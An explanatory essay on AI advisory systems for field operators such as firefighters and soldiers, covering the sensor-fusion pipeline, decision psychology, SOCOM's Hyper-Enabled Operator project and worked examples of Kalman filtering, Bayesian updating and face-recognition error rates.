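# AI systems that read a field operator's situation and recommend what to do next

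## What these systems do and where the idea came from

An advisory system is software that reads a situation and recommends an action to a person, the operator, who makes the final decision. Military writers usually call it an AI decision-support system. The operator may be a pilot, a medic, an emergency dispatcher, a soldier on patrol or the leader of a fire crew. These jobs differ widely, but in each one the operator knows less than they would like, has little time, and bears the consequences of a mistake.

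Everyday car navigation apps work in a similar way. They combine the car's position, the traffic and the destination to propose a turn, which the driver can ignore. Each part of this is harder in the field. The position may be off by a street or a floor, nobody has entered a destination, and some of the people or vehicles nearby may be hiding.

In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) found no single clean definition of the military versions in the literature and instead describe them by six functions. Such a system takes in many kinds of data, generates information suited to a particular user, lets users build their own displays, automates steps needed to carry out a decision, shares its store of information with other users, and exchanges data directly with older systems. These functions describe software for a headquarters, while an operator in the field sees a simpler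 sequence, which is easiest to follow in a single case.

### From sensors to a decision

In an invented example, a crew leader and two firefighters are on the second floor of a burning apartment building. They have searched every room except a bedroom at the far end of the corridor. A neighbour told the dispatcher that an old man lives in the flat, and nobody has seen him come out. The corridor is getting hotter and one firefighter's air is running low. The leader can search the bedroom or take the crew out now. The leader carries an advisory system linked to the crew's air gauges and location trackers, a thermal camera and the dispatcher's log.

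The sensing stage collects the system's inputs. Gauges, cameras and trackers turn physical signals into readings, and people add their own reports, such as the neighbour's. The result is a set of separate items: a cylinder pressure, a temperature, a position accurate to within a few metres, and a sentence the dispatcher typed nine minutes ago.

Fusion combines those items into one estimate of what is there and what is happening. If the tracker cannot distinguish the second floor from the third, the leader's last radio message may show which is correct. The result is the system's context, its stored description of the operator's situation: three people some way from the stairs, one unsearched room, perhaps one occupant, heat rising. Fusion requires access to data, which the system often lacks. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied two military planning tasks, ammunition resupply and the scheduling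 of air strikes, and concluded that access to data was a bigger obstacle than writing the software. Much of the data the software would need is in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

The system also needs a goal, because what to do depends on what the operator wants as well as on the estimate. It may take this goal from an order, the type of task or the operator's own behaviour. The leader wants to find the old man and bring two firefighters home, but no sensor measures how much danger to the firefighters is justified by the danger to him. This stage receives the context and any evidence of the operator's purpose, and passes on a statement of what would count as a good result and what the operator would refuse to risk.

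Given a situation and a goal, the software can generate courses of action and rank them. A course of action may be a single move or a whole plan with people and equipment assigned. Here the candidates might be to search the room with the full crew, to withdraw, or to withdraw and have a crew outside put a ladder to the bedroom window. In an example from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the equivalent output for a tactical air defender is a list of possible airborne threats and the friendly units available to intercept them.

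The system then has to turn a ranking, possibly with probabilities attached, into something a person crawling through smoke can take in, such as a few words in the ear, a light, or a vibration on one side of the body. It has to leave out nearly everything the earlier stages computed.

Finally, the leader decides. The recommendation is only one input, since the leader also feels the floor, hears the fire and knows which of the two firefighters is close to panic. The leader may follow the advice or do something else. Either action changes the situation, so the system starts sensing again. Some systems also help carry out the decision. The Maven Smart System, a US military targeting system, sends target information and fire orders to artillery units once a human has approved them.

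Errors carry through this sequence and are rarely obvious along the way. If fusion places the crew on the wrong floor, the later stages can all work correctly and still produce a sensible, well-worded recommendation for a corridor the crew isn't in.

### Maps, advisers and machines that act

A map that only displays information stops after fusion. It may show the leader a floor plan with three moving dots and the air left in each cylinder, but the leader still has to work out what to do. A machine that acts by itself completes every step without waiting for a person, as a sprinkler head does when it opens at a set temperature. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give two examples from air defence, Patriot and Aegis, which the US military deployed in the 1980s with expert systems (software that applies rules drawn from human specialists). Once operators had activated the automatic mode, Patriot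 and Aegis could engage incoming missiles and aircraft on their own.

An advisory system sits between the two, and the borders are not sharp. A map that colours one corridor red is already close to giving advice. At the other end, if a recommendation takes effect unless the operator objects within five seconds, the operator formally keeps the decision, but a busy operator will in practice have handed much of it over. In a March 2026 post, Admiral Brad Cooper wrote that humans would always make the final decisions about shooting and that AI tools could cut processes from hours or days to seconds. Both statements can be true, but they leave open how much judgement goes into an approval that takes seconds.

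### What the operator is already doing

Recommendations reach people who are in the middle of making up their own minds, so their value depends on how people do that.

The standard term for the operator's grasp of events is situation awareness. Mica Endsley, an engineering psychologist, set out the usual account of it in 1995, in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*. It has three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will probably happen next. The crew leader may perceive that the floor is hot, understand that fire has spread to the flat below, and expect the corridor to become impassable soon. A person can have the first level without the other two. Situation awareness is a state of the person, not the equipment. A tablet may show the correct position of the fire while the leader, who has not looked at it for two minutes,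 is wrong about where the fire is.

A second idea, the observe-orient-decide-act cycle or OODA loop, comes from the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. *The Hyper-Enabled Operator* (MacCalman, Grubb and colleagues, 2019) describes a competitor who observes relevant data, orients by combining it with experience and doctrine into a picture of the situation, decides among the available actions, acts, and then observes the outcome. Boyd advised completing the loop faster than the opponent, and with better actions. Each quick move changes the situation, so the slower side keeps acting on an outdated picture. Although a fire has no plans, it can also change faster than a crew can reassess it.

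The loop has greatly influenced military thinking about AI. In October 2026, *The Evolution of the Loop* (Chauhan, 2026) was still introducing US Army readers to an argument by James Giordano and Elise Annett that command procedures need an overhaul because AI is in the decision loop and the time for decisions is shrinking. But the loop is a limited guide to design because it names four steps without indicating how long each one takes or which of them people do badly. A designer who takes "decide" to mean "compare the options and pick the best" will build a system that does that.

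Experienced people under time pressure mostly do not compare options. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues established this in the 1980s by interviewing fireground commanders about difficult incidents. The commanders usually described seeing what kind of fire they faced and knowing more or less at once what to do, rather than choosing between alternatives as the researchers had expected. In Klein's model, called recognition-primed decision, a familiar situation brings to mind a typical action, along with some idea of which cues matter and what should happen next. The commander imagines carrying out the action to see whether it will work, not whether it is the best one. If it works, the commander does it. If there is a problem, the commander adjusts the plan, and considers another option only if no adjustment helps.

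One of Klein's best-known cases resembles the invented one. A lieutenant led a crew into a house to put out what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the living room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that size. He could not say what was wrong, but he ordered everybody out, and shortly afterwards the floor gave way. The main fire was in the basement, and he had not known the house had one.

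The leader in the corridor has probably settled on an action before the software has finished ranking the options, so a recommendation should add something the leader doesn't already have. A message that puts withdrawal at 70 per cent and searching at 30 either repeats what the leader already thinks or contradicts it without giving a reason, and in both cases it takes attention. It would have helped the lieutenant far more to know that the house had a basement and that the basement was burning. A system can supply cues the operator can't perceive, and it can check the intended action using calculations that people do badly under stress, such as whether the air will last for the search and the walk back to the stairs. It can also propose options, such as the ladder at the window, that a leader absorbed in deciding whether to search or leave might not think of.

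Klein's finding describes how experienced people decide, but it does not show that the actions they recognised were right, and it rests largely on what they remembered afterwards. Daniel Kahneman and Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in a joint 2009 paper that it deserves trust only where the environment is regular enough to learn from and the person has had the chance to learn it. A leader two months into the job has few patterns to recognise and might do well with a ranked list. Some operators also have time to compare options. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the planning of air strikes as a 72-hour cycle that routinely handles hundreds of targets. Planners have to match each target to a weapon, an aircraft, a crew, radio frequencies and refuelling, and often have to start again because the best matches cannot all be had at once. They cannot solve such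 a problem by recognising the answer, so software that generates and compares plans is clearly useful there, though this does not show that it would help in the corridor.

### How the idea developed

The idea behind these systems is about as old as interactive computing. In 1960 J.C.R. Licklider, who later directed computing research at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, wrote that he hoped human brains and computers would be closely coupled and think as no human brain had thought before. *The Emergence of Augmented Cognition*, a history of the field that grew out of this hope, describes the agency's Biocybernetics programme, which began in the 1970s and tested whether electrical signals from the scalp could control military devices and indicate how well a user was performing. The computers and neuroscience of the time were not advanced enough, and none of the results went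 into production systems.

The Pilot's Associate, which the agency (by then called DARPA) sponsored in the 1980s and early 1990s, is the first project that looks like a present-day advisory system. It was meant as an expert aid to improve a pilot's situation awareness and decisions, and it had five components. One of them, the Pilot Vehicle Interface, handled all interaction with the pilot. Its main task was already to infer the pilot's intentions, which it passed to the other four components. It also estimated the pilot's workload, adapted the cockpit displays to it, and compensated for behaviour that might lead to an error. The project used no sensors on the pilot's body. According to *The Emergence of Augmented Cognition*, it based its recommended courses of action on inferences about how the pilot and the aircraft were behaving.

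In the 1990s, civilian computing researchers took up the other half of the problem, the user's surroundings. Bill Schilit and his colleagues at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto wanted programs on small portable computers to adapt to where people carried them. Their paper *Context-Aware Computing Applications* (1994) described context in terms of where the user is, who is with the user and what resources are nearby. The uses were modest, such as a list of printers with the closest at the top. At the end of the decade, Anind Dey and Gregory Abowd of Georgia Tech widened the definition of context to any information that characterises the situation of a person, place or object relevant to what the user and the program are doing. They called a system context-aware if it used context to provide information or services relevant to the user's task. The task matters because it is easy to list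 everything within fifty metres, but nobody can tell which items are worth an interruption without knowing the task.

DARPA's Augmented Cognition programme, which began in 2001, returned to physiological sensors, aiming to measure a user's mental state as it changed. The earlier Pilot's Associate could judge a pilot's mental state only from outward behaviour. By 2001, researchers had portable equipment that could detect electrical activity in the brain, or use near-infrared light to detect changes in blood oxygen near its surface. The programme's experiments were designed to test whether a machine that detected overload in its user could adjust what it presented and when. "Augmented cognition" originally meant adapting a machine to a measured mental state in this way, but people now also use the phrase for AI that supports perception and decisions without measuring anything about the brain.

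### The Hyper-Enabled Operator

US Special Operations Command combined most of these strands in one project. It had spent about five years on an armoured suit, the Tactical Assault Light Operator Suit, which the press called the Iron Man suit. When that effort ended, the command shifted its focus from the operator's body to the operator's cognition. MacCalman and colleagues, writing from inside the command, give its definition of a Hyper-Enabled Operator as a special operations professional "empowered by technologies that enhance the operator's cognition at the edge". The technologies are meant to raise situation awareness, reduce mental load and speed up decisions. "The edge" means remote, complex or hostile places where the operator cannot count on a connection to distant computers. The definition covers pilots, boat drivers, door gunners and civil affairs staff as well as assault troops.

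The concept has four technical components: data and sensors, communications, computing, and the interface between human and machine. The sensors are meant to identify people and objects, and the communications to work without satellites. A computer on the operator's body answers quickly but is limited by weight and battery. A distant data centre can analyse far more, but the data must travel over a weak link and the answer arrives late. MacCalman and colleagues therefore propose tiers, with some processing on the operator, some on nearby machines that filter and compress the data, and the heaviest analysis in the cloud. The concept started from the Tactical Assault Kit, map software that the command had adopted early.

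SOCOM officials illustrated the purpose with scenes of soldiers facing a crowd. Task & Purpose's *Inside SOCOM's effort to build a 'hyper-enabled operator'* describes soldiers on patrol with a partner force who meet agitated villagers. Cameras on a soldier's backpack record heart rates, faces and body language, and software concludes that the villagers are hungry rather than angry and "advises on how to proceed". The scene described what officials hoped to build. C4ISRNET reported a similar one from a conference in May 2020, in which a lone soldier on a rooftop has to judge what the crowd below wants and whether to act. At that time, such a soldier's data went to analysts at a higher headquarters, and their analysis could take hours, days or weeks to come back. SOCOM hoped to have software do the analysts' work in near-real time. Its acquisition executive, James Smith, also said that existing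 translation tools failed on accents and dialects, which was a basic obstacle to building a system that could interpret a crowd's mood.

MacCalman and colleagues state the aim most boldly. They call it cognitive overmatch, the ability to dominate a situation by making informed decisions faster than the opponent, and they say that reaching it requires technology that will "asymptotically drive the observe-orient-decide portion of the OODA Loop to zero". Taken literally, this conflicts with leaving the decision to a person, who would have no time to make it, though "asymptotically" implies that the time only approaches zero. They also acknowledge that greater speed reduces accuracy, and that special operations forces would have to learn to manage the risk of acting on incomplete information. But if Klein is right, an experienced operator already spends little time choosing between options.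 Most of the time worth saving would then be in observing and orienting, where misreading the situation does the most damage.

MacCalman and colleagues list possible capabilities, from fused sensors and live translation to maps of social networks, but caution that carefully designed experiments must establish whether these speed up decisions. They wanted prototypes, tests with a decision point before each investment, and a willingness to count negative results as learning. This is a good standard, but speed is the only benefit they mention in that caution, and a tool can pass such a test by helping people make wrong decisions faster.

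The work that followed in public mostly covered the first half of the sequence. The project had a budget of $16 million in fiscal year 2020, according to ExecutiveGov's *USSOCOM to Address Future Warfare Challenges via Emerging Tech*. White, in *USSOCOM's HEO project spins off two official programmes*, reported that two of its products, a high-bandwidth communications link and an integrated situation awareness tool, would become programmes of record, which have a regular place in the budget. In 2022, slides from the Joint Acquisition Task Force, which ran the project, listed its areas of work as sensors and edge computing, automated analysis, and language translation. An account of fiscal year 2023 on the SOF Week conference site describes voice translation of Russian, Mandarin and Ukrainian without a cloud connection, ten prototypes of a device to detect surveillance by vehicles, and field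 trials with special operations soldiers in Lower Manhattan, where there are many electronic signals. The adviser itself was still a goal. Defense One's *Tomorrow's Special Operator?* (2023) described an effort called Automate the Analyst, which aimed to create a kind of always-on adviser in the operator's ear or line of sight, and noted that a demonstration of the offline translator showed a work in progress.

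It is unclear whether the project still exists under its own name. In 2026 the command's acquisition executive, Melissa Johnson, presented slides that describe the same task force as focused on drones and the autonomy of uncrewed systems, and do not mention the Hyper-Enabled Operator. That is some evidence that priorities have changed, but a slide deck can leave out a programme that continues elsewhere. HigherGov's *SOF Advanced Technology Development*, a commercial summary of the fiscal 2026 budget request, still mentions concepts and prototypes for "hyper-enabled teams". The experiments that the concept's proponents asked for are harder to trace than its name. None of these public accounts gives a figure for how much faster or better an operator decided with the equipment than without it.

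## Establishing where things are, who is near and what is happening

Every recommendation depends on the estimate that fusion produces. Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues, in ISIF Perspectives on Information Fusion (2023), call the things it estimates "entity states". An entity can be a firefighter, a corridor or a whole fire, and its state is whatever the operator needs to know about it, such as its position, type or next move. The estimate is a best guess with a margin of error, and the error matters as much as the guess because a dot on a map looks equally certain whether its position is accurate to within one metre or fifty.

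### The steps of fusion

In the burning apartment building, the leader's system might receive three reports within a minute. The thermal camera shows a warm shape six metres ahead. A tracker places one firefighter near the far end of the corridor. The dispatcher adds a note to the log about a man at a rear window.

The software has to convert these to the same coordinates and clock before it can compare them. *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II* (Llinas, Bowman and colleagues, 2004) calls this step common referencing. The camera measures distance and direction from the leader's helmet, the tracker uses coordinates for the building, and the log gives a street address. The times differ too, since the log records when the dispatcher typed the line, which may be minutes after anyone saw the man. Small errors in this step can lead to larger ones. If a vehicle is travelling at 15 metres a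 second and two clocks disagree by two seconds, the software will place it 30 metres from where it was, perhaps on another street.

The next step is association, or deciding which reports concern the same object. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, gives the example of a radar that reads 45 mph and a camera that reads 38. There may be two vehicles, or one vehicle that the instruments measured from different angles and with different delays. The usual method compares the gap between the readings with the instruments' errors. If the radar's typical error (its standard deviation) is 3 mph and the camera's is 4, the difference between them has a typical error of √(3² + 4²), or 5 mph. A gap of 7 mph is then only 1.4 typical errors, which is normal for a single vehicle. If each instrument had a typical error of 1 mph, the same gap would be about five typical errors,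 and the software should assume two vehicles. Better calculations later can't correct a wrong association. A search may end too early if the software merges two casualties into one, and a crew will be sent to look for a nonexistent person if it splits one casualty into two.

Once the software has matched a report to an object, it updates its estimate of that object's position and movement. It also classifies the object, since a warm shape could be an adult, a dog or a radiator. A classifier with categories only for people and dogs will divide its probability between them even when the camera is pointing at a hot-water tank, unless its designers allowed for "neither". Finally, the software infers an event from how the objects relate and change. A person in the bedroom, a fire in the flat below and a rising temperature suggest that the person is about to be trapped.

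In the late 1980s the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US defence research committee, sorted these tasks into numbered levels. *On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality* (2025) describes the resulting JDL model as the de facto standard and lists six levels, including some that researchers added later.

| JDL level | What the software estimates or does | In the burning building |
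|---|---|---|
| 0 | Signals and features | A patch of warm pixels in the thermal image |
| 1 | Individual objects | A person lying down, six metres ahead |
| 2 | Relations and situations | The person is in the bedroom, above the fire |
| 3 | Outcomes and impacts | The corridor will soon be impassable |
| 4 | The system's own performance | The tracker has become less accurate since the stairs |
| 5 | Refinement with the user | The leader corrects the floor number |

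The levels do not have to run in numerical order. Llinas and colleagues note that software can run one level without the others, and that a higher level can correct a lower one, as when knowledge of the crew's route rules out the third floor. The levels are also a convention. Steinberg and colleagues, several of whom helped shape the model, write "We made it up" and concede that level 4 fits awkwardly with the rest. But the levels are useful for judging claims about products. Tracking vehicles well is a level 1 ability, and it is poor evidence that a system can tell an ambush from a traffic jam.

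### Location

Suppose that the software is tracking one firefighter's distance from the stairs. From the last known position and a normal walking speed, it predicts 10 metres, with a variance of 16. (Variance is the square of the typical error, which here is 4 metres.) A radio beacon then measures 16 metres, with a variance of 4, or a typical error of 2 metres. The standard way to combine them is the Kalman filter, whose update, as *State Estimation* (2026) explains, is a weighted average of the prediction and the measurement. Each weight is inversely proportional to the variance, so the more precise source counts for more. In the form given by *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (2017), the calculation is:

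- Gain: K = 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.8
- New estimate: 10 + 0.8 × (16 − 10) = 14.8 metres
- New variance: (1 − 0.8) × 16 = 3.2

The gain is how far the estimate moves from the prediction towards the measurement, as a fraction of the distance between them. The new typical error is about 1.8 metres, smaller than that of either source. The error grows again as the firefighter moves. If the variance increases by 2 for each second without a measurement, it reaches 23.2 after ten seconds, which is higher than before the beacon's reading.

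The formula for the new variance does not use the measurement, so if the beacon had read 60 metres, the filter would have put the firefighter at 50 metres and reported the same variance of 3.2. Practical systems therefore test each measurement before using it. The prediction and measurement should typically differ by about √(16 + 4), or 4.5 metres, so a gap of 6 metres passes easily and a gap of 50 metres does not.

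This test works only if the stated variances are accurate. Llinas and colleagues treat reliability as a separate, second-order uncertainty about the quality of an input, and they list three remedies: discard poor data, adjust doubtful data before fusing it, or change the fusion method. For instance, if the beacon appears unreliable, the software can raise the beacon's variance from 4 to 144. The gain then falls to 0.1, and the estimate moves only to 10.6 metres.

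GPS and other satellite navigation systems are the main source of position outdoors, but their signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. In *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals*, Kassas distinguishes jamming, which drowns the signals in noise, from spoofing, which replaces them with counterfeits while the receiver appears to work normally. Jamming stops the measurements, and a well-designed filter's uncertainty estimate grows. Spoofing is worse for an advisory system because the filter keeps receiving precise but false measurements.

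On the night of 29 January 2026, at least seven ships approaching Los Angeles and Long Beach reported positions that jumped, and one large container ship briefly appeared to exceed 100 knots (Haley and Goward, 2026, *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*). The local harbour safety committee recorded in its minutes that a GPS testing event was the likely cause. All the ships reached port safely in clear weather. Software can easily reject a reported speed of 100 knots for a container ship, but an attacker who shifts the false position by a metre at a time can avoid triggering a speed check.

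Interference is now routine in some regions. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, reports an estimate by Benoit Figuet of the Zurich University of Applied Sciences that about 900 flights a day encounter it. Engineering News' *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* gives incident data from the International Air Transport Association showing 67 per cent more jamming and 193 per cent more spoofing in 2025 than in 2023. At sea, Dagens PS's *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön* (2026) reports that a monitoring station on the Danish island of Bornholm had already logged 30 cases in 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025. One cargo captain there described a full day without a usable signal, when the autopilot did not work and someone had to steer by hand. These counts depend on who reports and where the receivers are, so they are better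 evidence that interference is increasing than of how much it has increased.

In aircraft, one false position can spread into several instruments. Hunt describes maps that shift by miles, corrupted clocks and weather radar, and "pull up" terrain alarms that sound at a safe altitude. Some pilots switch the alarm off, and Ron Hay, who heads the international pilots' federation, worries that crews will lose trust in a warning that may one day be real. Airlines seem to be coping so far. IATA (2026) counted 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025, down from 1.42 in 2024, though that rate covers all accidents. Airliners also carry inertial navigation, radar, receivers for ground transmitters and two trained pilots. Aid workers and emergency crews usually have fewer alternatives, and Gaur reports in *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* that interference can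 leave them without reliable navigation or communications.

Satellite positioning often fails indoors, even without an attack, because walls and floors block or reflect the signal. A tracker can instead add up movements measured by motion sensors, but small errors accumulate quickly. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in measured acceleration becomes a position error of ½ × 0.01 × 60², or 18 metres, after one minute. Sensors on a boot reduce this drift because the software can correct errors at each step, when the foot is briefly still. Air pressure can indicate which floor someone is on, though heat and ventilation fans disturb it. Radio beacons help if somebody has installed them or the crew has time to drop them.

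The usual defence against a wrong position is a second source that fails for different reasons. Sweden's maritime authority advises ships to keep at least two independent ways of fixing their position, such as radar, landmarks and a compass. It can be hard to tell whether two sources are independent. Kassas explains that ships broadcast their GPS positions to one another, so a spoofed ship passes its false position on to its neighbours. An operator who compares two screens may therefore see the same false position on both.

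### People

An advisory system can locate people on its own side fairly easily because they carry trackers. It has to identify everybody else from what they look like, what they carry or what somebody says about them. A person with no tracker signal could equally be an enemy, a bystander or a colleague whose battery has died.

Face matching is the most familiar method, and the reliability of its alerts depends heavily on how rare the wanted people are. Suppose a camera films 10,000 passers-by, one of whom is on a watchlist. The software recognises a listed person 95 per cent of the time and wrongly matches an unlisted one 0.1 per cent of the time. On average, it will produce 0.95 correct alerts and about 10 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of its alerts will be correct.

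A stricter threshold makes a larger share of alerts correct but misses more listed people. At one false match in 100,000, about 90 per cent of alerts in the same crowd would be right if the hit rate held. Published tests show that such low rates are possible in good conditions. In the continuing evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best algorithms miss well under one per cent of listed people when the photographs are good portraits. London's Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, or roughly one in 300,000. Nobody counted the listed people who walked past unnoticed, so the share of listed people that the cameras caught is unknown. The police also chose the camera sites, whereas a soldier's camera may capture only half a face at dusk.

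An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups, so an operator who knows only that rate can't tell how far to trust a particular alert. Eight of the ten people in the London false alerts were black. In December 2025 the British Home Office published tests by the National Physical Laboratory of a tool that police use to search stored photographs. At one of the lower thresholds, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false candidate 0.04 per cent of the time for white subjects, 4.0 per cent for Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent for black subjects.

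In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams in an indecent exposure case after facial recognition returned him as a possible match and the victim picked him out of a set of photographs. According to *The New York Times*, he was about eight inches taller than the man she had described, and his phone placed him about twelve miles away. In January 2026 *404 Media* reported court testimony that Mobile Fortify, a phone app US immigration officers use to scan faces in the street, had returned two different names for the same detained woman, so at least one was wrong. These cases show that misidentifications happen, but we can't tell how often without knowing the number of searches.

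The Williams case also involves a problem of association. The software selected a man who resembled the suspect, and a resemblance close enough to cause a false match can also mislead a witness, so the victim's choice was not the independent confirmation it appeared to be.

Identification software would have to do much more to find that a crowd is hungry rather than angry, as it does in the SOCOM scene. It would have to measure bodily signs at a distance, infer emotions from them, and then infer what caused the emotions. Task & Purpose gave no test result for this.

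Measuring a person's face and heart rate is much easier than inferring their emotion, although movement and poor light spoil estimates of heart rate from video. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed research on faces and found that people scowl only about 30 per cent of the time when they are angry, and also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Heart rate helps little, because a fast pulse may mean anger, fear, heat or a run uphill. Erika Siegel and colleagues pooled about 200 experiments in 2018 and found no distinct bodily pattern for each emotion.

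A scowl is weak evidence of anger. Suppose that one villager in five is angry, and that angry people scowl 30 per cent of the time and everyone else 10 per cent. Seeing a villager scowl then raises the probability that he or she is angry from 20 to 43 per cent. Seeing no scowl lowers it only to 16 per cent, which is very little reassurance.

Averaging a system's readings over many faces in a crowd does not remove errors that the faces share. Bright sun makes everybody squint at once, and local manners affect everyone's expression. Averaging would work if the errors were independent and the designers knew how often people scowl in that village on that kind of day. Even a correct reading of anger would not reveal its cause, and there is no established facial expression for hunger. The claim that a system can read a crowd's feelings from faces has little support as it stands. Cameras can more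 plausibly report visible behaviour, such as people running or closing in on the patrol. A member of the partner force who speaks the villagers' language could ask them whether they are hungry.

### Events and repeated reports

To infer an event, the software starts with a probability for each possible explanation and changes it as evidence arrives. Suppose that the neighbour's statement and the time of day give a probability of 0.2 that somebody is in the unsearched bedroom. The leader opens the door and the thermal camera registers a human shape. If someone is there, the camera detects them with a probability of 0.8. If the room is empty, it still reports a person with a probability of 0.1, perhaps because of a hot mattress. Bayes' rule gives:

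0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 = 0.67

Now the dispatcher passes on a report of movement at the bedroom window. Such a report would arrive with a probability of 0.7 if the room were occupied and 0.2 if it were empty. The new calculation starts from 0.67:

0.67 × 0.7 / (0.67 × 0.7 + 0.33 × 0.2) = 0.875

Two imperfect reports have made an unlikely possibility probable. The decision to search or withdraw depends on both that probability and the harm each mistake would cause.

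The second step assumes that the reports are independent. But perhaps nobody saw movement at the window. The leader may have looked at the thermal image and said "possible casualty in the bedroom" over the radio, and the dispatcher may have typed this into the log, where the software read it as a new report. Given the first detection, the log entry would then be equally likely whether the room was occupied or empty. The two probabilities in the calculation would cancel out, and the answer would stay at 0.67. Software that misses the connection will report 0.875, and nothing in its calculation will reveal the error.

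The same mistake affects positions. If the beacon's reading of 16 metres reaches the Kalman filter a second time by another route, the estimate moves from 14.8 to 15.3 metres and the variance falls from 3.2 to 1.8, though nobody has measured anything new. Feedback between JDL levels adds more routes for repetition, because a conclusion drawn from a report can return as apparent support for that report. The software can recognise repeats if it keeps a record of provenance, meaning which source each piece of information came from and when. If that record is missing, cautious methods allow for possible overlap between sources by producing a less certain estimate, which wastes some information when the sources are independent.

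Updating also works only among the explanations a program already considers. Gary Klein's lieutenant was fighting a basement fire without knowing that the house had a basement. A program that considered only kitchen fires would have shifted probability from one kind to another as the heat rose. Llinas and colleagues describe a related limit in military data fusion, which mostly detects targets by comparing data with templates of known ones. They argue that detecting adversaries who keep changing their methods requires a second process that looks for unfamiliar patterns, but warn that finding such patterns reliably in live data is an unsolved challenge. A system can at least report that none of its explanations fits well, which is roughly what the lieutenant noticed.

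Much evidence about events comes as ordinary language, such as what a neighbour says. Older fusion software could not use it until a person had entered it in a fixed format, but language models can read it directly. Davidovic expects militaries to use agents built on these models for fusion because they can interpret unstructured reports and decide which sensor to consult next. An agent might notice, for example, that a drone's count of vehicles disagrees with intercepted fuel requests, and treat the disagreement as informative. She argues that this ability is also dangerous because the agent takes over interpretation that people used to do. The person who later approves an action is then judging a picture of the situation after the agent has made the main choices about how to interpret the evidence. She therefore considers the use of such agents for fusion in lethal settings unjustifiable.

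Her point about interpretation is strong, and it applies to any summary that an operator has no time to open. Her account of the technical advantage is weaker. A Kalman filter weighs conflicting sensors by their errors, yet she supposes that an older system probably just displays the output of the most confident sensor. She also says there is no public evidence that Lattice, the fusion and command platform made by the defence company Anduril, is built around a language-model agent.

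Language models have been tested on a simpler task, answering questions about stored sensor data. *Flash-Fusion* (Patherya, Dhekne and Romero, 2025) describes how a model asked for a user's location may invent one from a dataset that contains only accelerometer readings. The paper's system first checks whether the data can answer the question. The model then chooses from 24 predefined operations, and ordinary code does the calculation. Across data on human activity, heart signals and a bus fleet, the system answered 92.2 per cent of queries correctly, against 76.1 per cent for the best existing method tested. The gain supports keeping the arithmetic out of the language model. However, about one answer in thirteen was still wrong, and the system worked on tables loaded into memory, without the live and conflicting streams that a field operator would have.

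### Old records and missing ones

A report can be correct when somebody makes it and wrong when somebody uses it. A simple formula for this kind of decay is:

p(t) = b + (p₀ − b) × 2^(−t/h)

Here p₀ is the probability that the record was right when made, b is the base rate (the probability the software would assign without any record), t is the record's age, and h is the half-life, the time it takes for the record's advantage over the base rate to halve. Suppose a neighbour's sighting of the old man had a 0.9 probability of being right, the base rate is 0.2 and the half-life is 15 minutes. The probability that he is still there falls to 0.55 after 15 minutes and to about 0.38 after 30 minutes.

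The half-life is hard to choose because information goes out of date at different rates. A moving firefighter's position is out of date within seconds, while a wall may stay where it is for fifty years. A building's use can change in a week with no visible difference from above. The system must also measure a record's age from the date of the observation. If a clerk copies an old entry into a new database and the software uses the date of the copy, the record will appear recent. Outdated information about a site is central to accounts of the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

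New information does not automatically cancel old information either. Suppose a paramedic now reports an old man standing in the car park. The neighbour may have been wrong from the start, or the man may have walked out since. Llinas and colleagues call the first kind of correction belief revision and the second belief update. The software should trust the neighbour's other statements less only if the neighbour was wrong. The paramedic may also have seen a different old man. Llinas and colleagues add that when unreliable sources report at different times, the latest message to arrive should get no special priority. A dispatcher working through a backlog can easily send an older sighting after a newer one.

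All of this assumes the software can obtain the records. For the two planning tasks that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined, the algorithms largely exist already, since delivery companies such as UPS and Amazon solve similar scheduling problems every day. The US Air Force lacks the shared, current data that these companies keep on their vehicles, stock and staff. In one example from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, software planning the delivery of four missiles of a particular type finds a squadron with two suitable aircraft and two available pilots. It cannot determine whether the pilots are qualified to use that missile, because the squadron keeps that information itself, so someone has to ask the squadron.

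Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that over the past two decades the US military has improved how it shares intelligence and the locations of its own units, but has made little progress in sharing everyday facts such as ammunition stocks, available drivers and spare parts. The Pentagon's 2006 defence review had already called for better data sharing, and a memorandum of January 2026 again ordered the services to list their data and show how others can access it. Units sometimes have good reasons for withholding data. They fear that outsiders will misread it or won't know its limitations. This matters for fusion because a spreadsheet that its keeper knows is three weeks old and roughly right can look current and exact in a shared system. Opening access therefore helps only if units include the data's dates, sources and known errors.

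The finding comes from headquarters planning and does not apply to every problem in the field. Better access to information would help a great deal where somebody has already recorded the missing fact, as local property records might have done for the lieutenant's basement. It would not reveal a crowd's mood or bring a satellite signal through a concrete floor.

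## Working out what the operator wants and when to speak

What the software should tell the crew leader depends on the leader's goal as well as the state of the burning building. A leader who means to search the bedroom needs to know whether the air will last for the trip there and back to the stairs, while one who has decided to take the crew out needs to know whether the stairs are still clear. The software can get the goal in three ways: the operator states it, an organisation encodes it in advance, or the software infers it from what the operator does.

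### Stated and encoded goals

A stated goal is usually the easiest to interpret, but stating it takes attention, and people leave out most of what they want. A leader who says "find the man in the bedroom" won't add that both firefighters must get home safely. The operator also has to realise that help would be useful. *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that people with divided attention often miss the moments when an assistant could help.

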